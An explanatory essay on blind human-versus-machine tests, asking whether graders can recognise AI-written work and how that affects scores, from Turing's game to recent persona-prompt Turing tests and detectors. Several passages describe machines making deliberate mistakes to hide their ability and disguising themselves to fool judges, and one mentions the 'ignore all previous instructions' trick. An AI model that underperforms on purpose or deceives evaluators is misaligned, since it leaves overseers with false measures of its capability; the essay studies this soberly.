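# Can graders recognise the machine in a blind human-versus-machine test, and does it matter for the scores?

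## What a blind human-versus-machine test asks of its graders

A blind human-versus-machine test compares an AI system with people on the same tasks, using the same brief. The organisers remove the names from the finished work and shuffle it, and graders score each piece without being told who or what produced it. The design suits work that has no answer key and has to be judged by experts, such as explaining a point of law or reviewing a manuscript. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) describes a recent case in which former journal editors compared reviews of unpublished research papers. In the large majority of comparisons, they preferred the AI-written review to one by a well-paid human expert.

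A result like that is weaker evidence if the editors could tell which reviews the machine wrote. AI systems have habits of phrasing and layout, and an editor who spots them may mark a review up or down because a machine wrote it. So it matters both whether graders can recognise the machine and whether their scores change when they think they have.

### A test from start to finish

Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026), in *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, ran such a test with sixteen US professors of contract law. The professors first wrote questions of the sort a first-year student asks after class, and the researchers settled on forty. Some tested recall of a case or doctrine, while others set out a hypothetical dispute or raised a policy question.

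Each professor then wrote short answers to some of the forty questions. Boston reports in *The Uncomfortable Lesson of “Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers”* that they answered questions their colleagues had written, generally without looking anything up, as they would if a student stopped by their office. Two Google AI systems answered the same questions: Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model, and NotebookLM, which draws on documents its user supplies, in this case the professors' casebook. The professors and the AI systems are the respondents, meaning any person or system whose work is graded in the test.

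To hide who wrote each answer, Salinas and colleagues kept references to a particular professor's lectures or slides out of both the human and the machine answers. They also matched the AI answers to the human ones in length and structure, according to Stanford University's *AI outperforms law professors in blind study* (2026). Finally, they removed the names, lightly standardised the text and set the answers side by side in random positions.

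The professors then became the graders, the people who score the work, though in other tests a grader may be a program. Each professor compared two anonymous answers, chose the one they would rather give to a student, and could flag an answer as harmful to learning. The AI answers won 75.33% of 2,918 comparisons. The professors flagged 3.53% of the AI answers as harmful and 12.06% of their colleagues' answers. The panel was small and unusual, with sixteen professors, many of them from top law schools, and they judged only short answers. Still, the study has the design that concerns us, in which people and the machine work separately from the same brief and experts mark the answers after they have been made anonymous and shuffled.

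*Bye-bye, Bluebook* (2025) tested OpenAI's o3 model on the citation exam that American law reviews, the journals of the law schools, set for their applicants. The researchers transcribed the model's answers into the medium and layout that human applicants used. This single machine script was placed among the human ones, and the journals marked it with the ordinary rubric. Five law reviews returned usable scores. They marked the script blind where practicable, but otherwise the graders knew which script was the machine's.

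### Two different questions

A grader can try to identify who made an anonymous piece of work or score how good it is. The organisers know who made each piece, so they can check the identifications, but for most of the work in these tests nobody has an answer key for the scores. The law professors were asked to score, and they could complete every comparison without forming any view about who wrote what.

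*AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues, 2026) examines both questions using the same graders. For each of eight research projects, a graduate student or postdoc who worked on the topic wrote a one-page plan, as did three AI assistants (ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek). Four senior researchers read all 32 plans, judged whether a human or an AI had written each one, and then scored it from 1 to 5 on four aspects, including clarity and feasibility.

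The graders recognised the AI plans 79% of the time, but scored them about the same as the human plans, with averages of 3.51 and 3.52. They recognised DeepSeek's plans 81% of the time and gave them the highest average of any planner, 3.74. A respondent can therefore be easy to recognise and still score well, though the ranking of the planners could easily change in a repeat, because the test had eight projects and four graders, all of them co-authors of the paper.

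Conversely, a reply can be a very good imitation of a person and still earn no marks from an examiner. The classic illustration comes from *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950), in which the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game where a machine tries to pass for a person. In his specimen answers, the player declines to write a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, saying it never could write poetry. Asked to add 34957 to 70764, it pauses for about thirty seconds and gives 105621, but the right answer is 105721.

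### Turing's game

Turing began with a game in which an interrogator questions a man and a woman, who are out of sight and known only as X and Y, and must then say which is the man. The replies are typewritten so that the interrogator can't judge by tone of voice. The man tries to cause a wrong answer, while the woman tries to help the interrogator. Turing thought her best strategy was probably to tell the truth.

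Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. Later in the paper, he has a man play the other part. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* describes the version most people now call the Turing test, in which the interrogator tries to tell a machine from a person. "Judge" fits this role because the interrogator decides which party is human and doesn't mark the quality of the replies.

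Turing never stated a clear pass mark, but he predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questions. A machine at that level would mislead the judge in three games out of ten, compared with five out of ten if the judge guessed at random. Some later writers treat this prediction as the pass mark. Others, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains, require the machine to beat chance at convincing the judge that it is the human, or compare the judge's errors with those in Turing's original game with a man and a woman. All of these criteria depend on how often the judge makes the right identification.

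In 1952 Turing described another version of his test, in which each member of a jury questions one hidden player. He noted that jurors afraid of looking foolish might call every player a machine. Such a juror would catch every machine but misidentify every human, so the detection rate for machines alone doesn't show whether graders can tell the two apart. Liu and colleagues report both rates, with graders correctly identifying 79% of AI plans and 72% of human plans.

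Unlike the law professors, a judge in Turing's game knows that one of the two players is a machine, can follow up a suspicious reply with another question, and gets help from the human player. A grader usually reads finished work, and the human respondents have no reason to signal that they are human.

Turing conceded that the odds might be "weighted too heavily against the machine". Slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give away a man pretending to be a machine, and a machine would likewise give itself away by calculating too well, unless it made mistakes on purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an intelligent machine that refuses to lie, which a judge could identify by asking whether it was a machine. Turing accepted that an intelligent machine might do badly in his game, and he took success as a sign of thinking but drew no conclusion from failure.

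### Feigenbaum's expert judge and Ng's remote worker

In *Some Challenges and Grand Challenges for Computational Intelligence* (2003), the American computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum proposed a test of how well a machine reasons, in place of Turing's test of how widely it can converse. A computer competes against an elite practitioner in each of three fields, for example astrophysics, computer science and molecular biology. The human player and the judge must both belong to the US National Academies and work in the field being tested. The judge sets problems and asks for explanations and theories, as one might with a colleague. The organisers may restrict the conversation to the field's jargon to keep everyday language out of it.

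Feigenbaum wanted to test the quality of reasoning, but his test, too, is an identification test. Each expert judge tries to tell, at better than chance level, which player is the Academy colleague and which is the computer. The computer meets the challenge if one of the three judges cannot do so reliably.

Whether graders can identify the machine is a useful measure of its quality only up to the level of the human experts. If the computer reasons worse than an Academy member, an expert should notice, and the failure is informative. But an expert should also notice if it reasons better. Feigenbaum called this a paradox. An "ultraintelligent" computer would fail his test because it would offer sound theories that no human had yet reached, which would make it easy to tell from the elite scientist. A scoring test can still give such a machine a higher score, at least while the graders can follow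 its work.

In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng (2026) proposes a Turing-AGI Test in which the grader does not have to identify the computer. He defines AGI, artificial general intelligence, as AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. The subject, either a computer or a skilled professional, gets a machine with internet access, a browser and Zoom. The grader, whom Ng calls the judge, designs several days of work and does not reveal it in advance. For example, the subject might train as a call-centre operator and then take calls, with feedback along the way. A computer passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

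Ng argues that the original Turing test rewards the wrong skill. In the Loebner Prize, a long-running Turing-test competition, simulated typing errors helped programs fool the judges, whereas developers today mostly want systems that do useful work. He keeps one feature of Turing's test, the freedom to ask for anything, because developers can tune their systems to a fixed set of questions. His letter has no rule about hiding from the grader whether the subject is a computer or a person. It would be easy to anonymise a remote worker without a webcam, but a system that announced at the start that it was a machine could still pass under Ng's criterion.

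### What can go wrong when the grader guesses

When a human-versus-machine test is decided by scores, those scores have to depend on the work, not on who or what produced it. The usual safeguard is blind grading, in which graders are not told the source. But the work may still contain cues to its source in its style or substance.

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) describe cues that could reveal an AI model's work in *GDPval*, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks from 44 occupations, in which experts rank unlabelled work by people and AI models. The researchers removed model names from the filenames but left style and content unchanged. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. These cues are mostly stylistic, but the physicists who graded the research plans also noticed cues in the content.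 They took round-number timelines as a sign of AI, and a reference that only an insider at a particular institute would make as a sign of a human author.

Cues create suspicion, the probability a grader assigns to a piece of work being machine-made. Suspicion comes in degrees, so a yes-or-no guess loses information. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), university admissions officers rated essays on a scale from "Very likely human" to "Very likely AI", and rated their quality on a separate scale. A researcher can then check whether the two ratings are correlated. Graders can also suspect the wrong respondent, so a person whose prose looks too tidy may get a lower score.

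Suspicion harms the test when it leads to scoring bias, a difference in score caused by the grader's belief about the source rather than by the quality of the work. Average scores alone cannot reveal this bias. The near-identical averages for the research plans might mean that the plans were equally good and the graders fair, or that the AI plans were better and the graders marked them down.

Organisers try to prevent this with disguise, which here means any step anyone takes that hides the source of the work from graders. Matching the length of the law answers disguised the machine's work. Liu and colleagues also disguised the human plans, by having ChatGPT correct their grammar so that mistakes would not reveal that a person had written them. A respondent can also disguise itself, as Turing's player does by pausing for thirty seconds and getting a sum wrong.

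How much disguise a test needs depends on which of three views is right. The first is that graders will recognise a human-level system whatever the organisers do, because it will differ from people in what it knows and gets right as well as in how it writes. The second is that a system trying to pass for a person would fool the graders, because human style is easy to imitate, as experience with Turing tests shows. The third is that blinding is meant to keep the scores fair, so the machine need not fool anyone as long as the graders' guesses do not affect the marks they give.

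## The view that graders would recognise the machine

Even if a system performs as well as people overall, it might write, succeed and fail differently from them, and an attentive grader could then recognise its scripts even though they are anonymous.

Sempere (2023), in *There will always be a Voigt-Kampff test*, thinks it plausible that people will still find ways to identify AI systems as those systems improve, and lists peculiarities that might give them away. The title refers to the test for telling androids from humans in the film *Blade Runner*. The essay is about AI in general, but graders in a blind test could notice many of the same peculiarities.

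### Cues of style, ability and error

Style cues include phrasing, layout and length. Sempere expected language models to write blandly and to favour certain expressions. Such habits have little to do with the quality of the work.

Ability cues come from doing something too well. A respondent might answer faster than anyone can type, write expertly about both contract law and plasma physics, or complete a long calculation without a mistake. Turing called the last of these "deadly accuracy".

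Error cues are mistakes that no competent person would make. Sempere's examples, from January 2023, include badly drawn hands and teeth in generated images, and language models that couldn't read pictures made of keyboard characters. Image generators have since become much better at drawing hands, so a particular error cue may not last long.

Yan, in *A Honey Turing Test*, looks for ways to provoke such errors. An image classifier can label a photograph of a cat as guacamole after changes too slight for a person to notice. A judge who showed both players the altered photograph could learn a lot from their answers. Yan warns that the wrong answer has to be one no human would give, because a judge may confuse a machine whose mistakes look like typing errors with a dyslexic person.

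A machine of human-level quality may still be easy to pick out, because very different scripts can add up to the same overall score. Suppose an exam gives 60 marks for recalling cases and 40 for judgement. A good lawyer gets 42 and 36, and an AI system gets 60 and 18. Both score 78, but perfect recall alongside poor judgement would make most graders suspicious. Style may not count towards the total at all. Even if the two respondents scored the same on every question, they could have lost marks for different reasons.

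A grader also doesn't need one decisive cue, because several weak ones can add up to a fairly confident guess. Suppose half the scripts are machine-made, and one script has five unrelated features, each one and a half times as common in machine work as in human work. Together they raise the odds that a machine wrote it from even to about 7.6 to 1, or a probability of 88%. Real cues overlap, since a system that writes long answers may also tend to use headings, so the true figure would be lower.

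Organisers can remove many style cues by rewriting the scripts, but ability and error cues are much harder to remove because they are part of what graders assess. A grader who checks an answer for accuracy will notice that it has no slips, and a grader must notice an absurd mistake to take marks off for it. This seems to be the best argument that blinding can't fully hide which scripts are the machine's.

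### The price of hiding a strength

A machine could avoid ability cues by holding back, as Turing suggested when he had it make arithmetic mistakes on purpose. IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI* reads the wrong sum in his specimen dialogue as one of these mistakes. If this was deliberate, he chose the mistake well, because 105621 is the answer you get if you forget to carry the one from the tens column to the hundreds, which is an ordinary human slip. Turing thought a mechanical fault would probably show itself in an unsuitable choice of mistake. An answer of 12, for example, would have avoided an ability cue but introduced an error cue.

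In a scoring test, though, a deliberate mistake lowers the machine's score. If the machine does its best, graders may recognise it and may no longer score it fairly, but if it hides its strengths, its scores will understate what it can do. The organisers can't easily correct for this afterwards, because a convincing deliberate mistake looks just like a real one.

The dilemma is worse for some strengths than for others. Organisers can hide the machine's speed by holding its answers back until the people have finished, and this loses nothing unless they want to measure speed. But they can't hide its accuracy or breadth of knowledge without making its work worse, and the work suffers most in the areas where the machine is furthest ahead of people.

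Turing knew that a machine might think in a way "very different from what a man does", and he called this a very strong objection to his game. He replied that it need not trouble us if someone can nevertheless build a machine that plays the game well. This defence is reasonable for a game in which only success counts as evidence, but it doesn't help much with a scoring test, whose organisers also want a fair score for a capable machine that can't pass as a person.

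### French's questions about unconscious associations

The psychologist Robert French went further and argued that a machine would fail even if it tried its hardest. In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990), he claimed that only something that had experienced the world as humans have could pass. He imagined an island where seagulls are the only flying animals. The island's philosophers certify something as able to fly only if they can't tell it from a seagull on a radar screen, so jets, helicopters and hummingbirds all fail.

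French's argument matters for identification because it implies that even a very intelligent machine would be easy to recognise. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it is not an objection to Turing's own claim, since Turing drew no conclusion from a machine failing the test.

French's method relies on what he called subcognitive questions, which draw on the unconscious associations people build up over a lifetime. Some ask people to rate made-up names, such as "Flugly", from 0 (completely implausible) to 10 (completely plausible).

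French expected people to find "Flugly" rather sweet as a child's name for a teddy bear, because it brings to mind "snugly", "cuddly" and the Ugly Duckling, but to rate it badly as the surname of a glamorous film star. Before the test, the judge puts fifty to a hundred of these questions to a sample of people from the same culture as the human player, and averages their ratings. The judge then asks both players the same questions. The player whose ratings are closer to the averages is almost certainly the human. A machine can't look up an invented word, and programmers can't store a rating for every word that somebody might invent.

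French expected critics to call such questions unfair and ask the judge to leave them out. He replied that nobody can separate them from ordinary questions, because people use the same associations when they rate a joke, an advertising slogan or a line of poetry, or make an analogy. In *Peeking behind the screen* (2000), he added questions about the body. One asks whether holding a mouthful of Coca-Cola feels most like a mouthful of cold soup, a slap on the backside, a cup of cold water over the head or a foot waking up after being asleep. Everyone he had asked chose the foot.

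Some of this applies to blind grading. A test may well ask for slogans or analogies, and the physicists relied on a cue from lived experience when they took an insider's reference to a particular institute as a sign of a human author. But in tasks like these, a missing association usually makes the work worse, and a slogan that doesn't work deserves a low mark whoever wrote it. If a machine's slogans scored as well as people's, the machine would already have much of what French thought it must lack, and graders would have fewer of his cues to use.

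### Can a machine learn the associations from text?

Turney (2001), in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, accepted that the Turing test demands a kind of intelligence that is too human, but denied that French's questions would expose a machine without a body. People leave traces of their associations in what they write, so a program might recover those associations by counting how often words appear near each other. Turney did this with a search engine that covered about 350 million web pages.

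For the film star, Turney took the pages that mentioned both "actress" and "glamorous" and counted how many had a word beginning with "Flu" close to "actress". He found one among 12,216 pages. The matching counts were 4 among 21,682 for an accountant in a film and 421 among 508,833 for a teddy bear. He had decided in advance to rate the lowest proportion 1 and the highest 10, with the other in between. The film star got 1, the accountant 2 and the teddy bear 10. French had suggested the same order, but thought the name a good one for the accountant.

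French and Labiouse (2001), in *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions*, tried the method on other questions and got strange results. They asked 26 undergraduates to rate lawyers as various things, including sharks, telephones and slimeballs. The students rated "slimeballs" near the top, but the program gave it the lowest rating, 1.06 out of 10. The program also rated "John" the best of twenty first names for a father, and the best for a mother. The words "father" and "mother" tend to appear in the same places, and nothing in the program represented the fact that mothers are women. French and Labiouse also objected to the "Flugly" result, because a search for "Flu" would give the same rating to "Fluviana", which might suit a film star well.

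Their criticisms applied to a program that only counted neighbouring words. Today's language models learn from far more text and take account of context, so they don't confuse mothers with fathers. But French and Labiouse also argued that a well-prepared judge would try out questions on the program beforehand and keep only those it didn't answer like a human. This argument doesn't depend on how crude the program was. The machine would go unrecognised only if the judge couldn't find any such questions. A few good answers therefore don't refute French, although a better model makes the judge's search longer.

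French later softened his view. In one of his favourite questions, the players press their palms together, fold down their middle fingers until the knuckles touch, and try to part each of the other pairs of fingers. The ring fingers won't separate. In *Dusting Off the Turing Test* (2012), he pointed out that somebody has probably posted the answer online, where a machine could find it. He also thought that a machine with recordings of everything millions of people had seen, heard and said might build associations similar enough to ours to pass the test.

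Later that year, in *Moving Beyond the Turing Test* (2012), he still expected no machine to pass in the foreseeable future, because there would always be other quirks to ask about, such as how long a person takes to multiply two large numbers. By then he thought this was a good reason to stop trying. He asked whether anyone needed computers that made spelling mistakes or added numbers wrongly to pass for human.

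### Judges who are told to unmask the machine

Forecasters have set a formal standard for a test with determined judges, the "adversarial" Turing test. *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, requires conversations of at least two hours. The judges and the human players must all be experts on how current AI systems fail. The judges do their best to unmask the machine, and the human players do their best to show that they are human.

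To pass, the machine has to persuade at least half the judges that it is more human than at least a fifth of the human players. With five human players, it would pass if half the judges named one of the people as the impostor. The combined estimate of 175 forecasters for the first pass was May 2029.

A second Metaculus question asks when the first "weakly general" AI system will appear and sets four conditions, one of them a Turing test. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that the Turing test is the hardest of the four because it is the only adversarial one, in which someone is trying to make the machine fail.

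A machine can fail an adversarial test for reasons that have little to do with how well it works. *AGI When?*, a prediction-market question about a similar test, lists "a high level of skill at deception" among the things a machine would need. Sempere, forecasting when an AI system would pass an adversarial test against a person in the top 5% who could consult experts, thought it might take a very long time even if AI was already having a large economic effect, because the system could still have peculiarities. A commenter on *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*, a set of forecasts by a forecasting group, agrees and adds that a system could also pass the test and have little economic effect, for instance if it cost too much to run.

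The result also depends on the judge. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) summarises Hayes and Ford's 1995 objection that when a machine passes, we can't tell whether it is intelligent or the judge wasn't clever enough to ask informative questions.

### From judges to graders

Even if the forecasters are right that expert judges will go on unmasking AI systems for some years, graders may not recognise them. French's judge surveys people in advance, picks the questions and can try them on the machine beforehand. A grader sees only answers to the brief, and a brief about contract law won't ask about Flugly. The grader is also busy working out whether the answer is right.

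A grader who knows that a machine took part may start looking for it. Speranza (2015), in *Turing and Grice on rationality*, describes a study in which Ayse Saygin used transcripts from the Loebner Prize contests of 1994 to 1999. Participants who knew that computers were involved responded significantly differently from those who didn't. Knowing about the machine seems to change how people read, but this doesn't show that they become better at spotting it.

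An adversarial test is most informative about graders when the machine passes. If expert judges can't identify it in two hours of hostile questioning, a grader reading a short answer to a fixed question is unlikely to do better. A grader may still fail to recognise a machine that the judges identified, because the graded work might not include the questions that exposed it.

Graders have one advantage over most judges because they may read a great deal of work by the same machine. In the contract law study, the professors averaged about 180 comparisons each. A turn of phrase that seems ordinary in one answer may stand out by the twentieth. The human answers came from many people, so each person's habits would repeat less often.

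The adversarial test is a much better guide when graders can question the respondent, as in Ng's proposal for several days of remote work. Turing compared his own game to a viva voce, an oral exam that shows whether a candidate understands a subject or has learnt it by rote. The examiner can follow up anything odd, and also sees how fast the answers come and how many subjects they cover. A grader with a single written answer has much less evidence. A flawless paragraph about contract law could come from a machine or from a good professor who checked it carefully.

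## The view that imitating human style is easy

People who hold this view think graders recognise a machine only when nobody has prompted it to write like a person. They can point out that programs far weaker than today's have fooled some of the people who talked to them, and that current language models pass conversational Turing tests. If so, a system that matches people at difficult work should also be able to match their style when asked. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* quotes Cameron Jones, a psychologist who ran the best-known recent test: "It's relatively easy to prompt these models to be indistinguishable from humans". But Jones was warning people about strangers online, and whether his claim also holds for graded work still needs checking.

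### Programs that fooled people before language models

ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in 1965, looked for trigger words in what a person typed and gave a stock reply or repeated the person's sentence with the pronouns swapped. Kenneth Colby's PARRY simulated a paranoid patient. *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (Shieber, 1994) describes a 1972 experiment in which psychiatrists read transcripts of conversations with PARRY and with real patients, and did no better than chance at picking out the program.

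Playing a paranoid patient helped PARRY a great deal, because such patients often ignore questions or give irrelevant answers, so the program's failures looked like symptoms. Weizenbaum mocked the result by announcing a model of an autistic patient that never responded and so needed only a typewriter with no computer attached.

Shieber was a referee at the first Loebner contest, in Boston in 1991. The ten judges were members of the public with no special knowledge of computing, and each spent about seven minutes with each of six programs and two people. Every player kept to one announced topic, and the rules barred the judges from using "trickery or guile". Each judge then ranked the players and drew a line between those they judged human and those they judged machines.

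The judges mistook a program for a human eight times out of a possible sixty. Five of those verdicts were for the winner, Joseph Weintraub's program, whose topic was "whimsical conversation". A program that is supposed to be whimsical can talk nonsense without being recognised as a machine, and Shieber thought Weintraub had found a loophole and deserved to win. The program's transcripts also contain misspellings and stray characters, such as a bracket in the middle of "prefer", but Shieber attributes the win to the choice of topic.

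Three judges mistook Cynthia Clay, one of the two human participants, for a machine. She had chosen to talk about Shakespeare, and at least one judge thought no human could know so much about him.

Weak programs fooled some judges partly because their designers gave them roles that excused bad answers. That trick doesn't help when answers are scored, because a grader who asked for an explanation of a contract case would give no marks to a whimsical reply.

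### Jones and Bergen's three-party test

*Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) reports a public online test in which GPT-4 passed in 49.7% of games with the best prompt tested, compared with 22% for ELIZA and 66% for the human players. However, each judge talked to only one player, and a judge who has nobody to compare that player with may call everyone human.

Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, returned to the arrangement in which the judge questions a person and a machine at the same time. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at UC San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant judged four rounds and was the human player in four more. The judge saw two text chats side by side for up to five minutes, then said which player was human, how confident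 they were, and why. The conversations had a median of eight messages, and each message was limited to 300 characters.

Jones and Bergen mainly tested GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, each with two versions of the instructions. In both versions, they told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the judge it was human, and they gave it facts the human players would know, such as recent news. The longer version added a persona prompt, an instruction to play a young, introverted person who knew internet culture and used slang. They had chosen this persona after trying five prompts on seven models. They also included ELIZA and GPT-4o, without the persona, to check that judges could spot a weak imitation.

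The table gives each machine's win rate over 1,023 games, meaning the share of its games in which the judge picked it as the human.

| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
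| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

A machine that judges couldn't tell from a person would win half its games. GPT-4.5 with the persona won significantly more than half in both groups, so judges tended to pick it as the human over the real person. Jones and Bergen explain that judges compare each player with their own idea of a human, and a model can fit that idea better than a human does. This also helps to explain ELIZA's wins. Some judges chose it because they didn't think an AI would be so rude or sarcastic.

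Because five minutes is short, Jones and Bergen repeated the test with 205 Prolific participants and 396 fifteen-minute games. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. With the persona prompt, GPT-5 won 59% of its games and Llama 56%, while ELIZA won 17%. The conversations were nearly three times as long as before, but judges who exchanged more messages did no better.

In the five-minute games, 61% of conversations included small talk, and only 12% tested knowledge or reasoning as an examiner would. The most accurate judges typed something strange, such as nonsense words, or used a standard trick for derailing a language model, such as telling it to ignore all previous instructions. Judges also tended to be right when they decided a player was human because the player didn't know something any AI would know.

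### Finnish, group chats and speech

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a model to do worse in Finnish, which is much rarer than English in training data and differs a lot between formal and everyday speech. Thirty-six people in Finland played a three-party game against ChatGPT 5.2. They could ask anything, with no time limit, and the games took 30 to 100 minutes. At the end, 17 judges identified the human correctly, 16 got it wrong and 3 were undecided.

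Segersven and Henttonen decided in advance that the model would pass if the judges' accuracy didn't differ significantly from chance. This criterion makes a small test easier to pass than a large one. With 17 right out of 33 firm verdicts, the judges' true accuracy could be anywhere from about a third to two thirds. The result still shows that the model was not easy to recognise, even in games that lasted much longer than five minutes.

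The Finnish judges were wrong most often when they relied on language. They treated colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human, but the model used it freely. Segersven and Henttonen score each strategy by subtracting the number of wrong verdicts from the number of right ones and dividing by the total, so a score of 0 means chance. Judgements based on language scored −0.35, those based on memories, feelings and tastes scored 0.14, and those based on the known habits and limits of language models scored 0.29.

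People did better in a test with 17 people and 19 AI agents, reported in *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026). Groups of four chatted for three minutes, and each player then said which of the others were human. An answer counted as correct only if it named every human and nobody else, so a guesser would be right one time in eight. The people were right 72% of the time, although half of the players they named as human were machines. The agents ran on fairly small open models, with at most about 20 billion parameters, and their writing differed from the people's in obvious ways. The people's messages averaged 5.3 words, while the agents' were more than three times as long and contained about half as many spelling mistakes. This is a small trial of weak models, but it shows that giving a model a personality, as the researchers did, doesn't always hide that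 it is a machine.

Success in text may not carry over to speech either. *Human or Machine?* (2026) tested systems that talk aloud, and human judges correctly identified 84% of the dialogues between a person and a machine and 70% of those between two people. This would matter for a test like Ng's, in which the remote worker might have to take phone calls.

### Differences that people overlook

A judge can fail to recognise the machine because its text really is like a person's, or because the judge misses the differences. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) set out to separate these explanations in *Beyond pass or fail*. They used written answers instead of live chat, so their experiment is closer to blind grading than the others.

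People and AI models read short stories involving themes such as deception, irony and misunderstanding, and explained what a character was thinking or doing. The researchers kept only the answers that earned full marks, so nobody could spot the machine by its mistakes. They then showed each of 3,824 participants one story with a human answer and an AI answer, and asked half of them which answer was the human's and the other half which was the AI's. About half the participants judged GPT-4's answers, and the rest judged GPT-5's.

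Zhao and colleagues measure accuracy with d′, a statistic that corrects for any tendency to favour the first or second answer. It is the judge's hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, both converted to z-scores, and 0 means that the judge is guessing. When people looked for the AI's answer, d′ was 1.36 for GPT-4 and 0.77 for GPT-5. When they looked for the human's answer, it was 1.10 for GPT-4 and 0.27 for GPT-5. Nobody had told either model to imitate a person, so newer models may become harder to recognise even without that instruction. This is good evidence that human style is easy to imitate.

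The differences remained, however. A simple statistical model using twelve features, including length, punctuation and typing errors, could still tell GPT-5's answers from human ones 92.5% of the time, compared with 98.3% for GPT-4's. People still treated length as a sign of a machine, which had worked for GPT-4 but no longer worked for GPT-5. The useful cues for GPT-5 were dense punctuation and a lack of typing errors. Frequent chatbot users made better use of these cues when looking for the AI's answer, and GPT-5, as a judge, scored above 2.

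Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Turing Bench*, found a similar gap in 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's five-minute test. The human judges in that test were correct on 55% of these pairs. GPTZero, a commercial detector that relies on the probability a language model assigns to each word, was correct on 89%.

The persona prompt cut the accuracy of the human judges from 69% to 40%, that of Claude Opus 4.6 from 96% to 59%, and that of GPT-5.5 from 93% to 58%, but GPTZero did about equally well with and without it. The slang and the invented character seem to have misled readers who paid attention to what the players said, while leaving the statistical pattern of the words much the same. However, GPTZero was right about only 59% of the pairs with ELIZA, which is not a language model, while Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 recognised ELIZA every time.

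A persona prompt might therefore hide the machine from a language-model grader about as well as it does from people. The organisers could still identify the machine's scripts with a detector, but that would affect the scores only if the graders saw the results.

### Writing like a particular person

Some graders know the people whose work they are marking, especially in a small field. They may notice that a script doesn't sound like any of those people, even if it sounds human.

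In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to write replies to sixty questions in a volunteer's voice, trying five ways of drawing on about ten years of the volunteer's private messages. Seven friends and five strangers ranked the imitations alongside the volunteer's real replies. The friends most often ranked the real replies first, but the strangers, who had only a basic profile of the volunteer, ranked some of the imitations first more often than the real replies. One volunteer and twelve readers are too few for firm conclusions, but the contrast is what one would expect if knowing a person helps readers recognise their writing.

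Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, turned the same problem into a live chat called the Personal Imitation Game. A judge talks to someone they know and to an impersonator, and must say which is which. Thirty people first played in groups of three friends, and the judges were right in 17 of 30 rounds. The researchers then built an impersonator of the paper's lead author from Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, an archive of 434,085 messages, a personality test and a short autobiography.

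Twenty of the author's friends played against the AI without knowing that one was involved. They chose the AI over a human friend who was imitating the author in 7 of 10 rounds, and chose the author over the AI in 13 of 20. Neither result can be distinguished from chance, so the study doesn't show whether the AI is more convincing than a friend or less convincing than the author. The players' comments are more useful. Several said that the AI overdid the imitation, with too many emojis and the same greeting three times in the same format. One noticed that it let an insult pass when the real author would have pushed back.

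Models also have trouble imitating the everyday style of ordinary writers. *Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025) tested them on texts by 400 people. Each model received five samples of a person's writing and a summary of another text by that person, and then had to write that text in the person's style. Programs trained to recognise an author attributed about 95% or more of the imitated news articles and emails to the person being imitated, but only about a fifth of the blog posts. Even when GPT-4o had the samples, the AI-text detector GPTZero classed fewer than 1% of its texts as human, except for emails, where the figure was 17%. The highest figure for any model was 54%, for Gemini 2.0 Flash on emails. Giving the models more samples made little difference.

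Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, asked nine open models to reply to posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit in the style of particular users. They then trained a classifier to tell the imitations from real replies, where 50% accuracy would mean it could not tell them apart. With a description of the user's interests and style in the prompt, the classifier was right at least 85% of the time. The description itself had almost no effect on accuracy. Adding ten of the user's own replies lowered accuracy by about 2 to 6 percentage points, and adding relevant earlier posts lowered it by another 2 to 10. Even when the researchers generated twenty drafts and picked the one that looked most human, accuracy usually stayed well above chance.

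The versions that were hardest to detect were also less similar in meaning to what the real user wrote. On Bluesky, the median similarity fell from 0.34 to 0.28 on a scale where 1 is an exact match. Pagan and colleagues see a trade-off between sounding human and saying what the human would have said. A reply can differ from the user's and be just as good, so the lower similarity doesn't show that disguise makes work worse.

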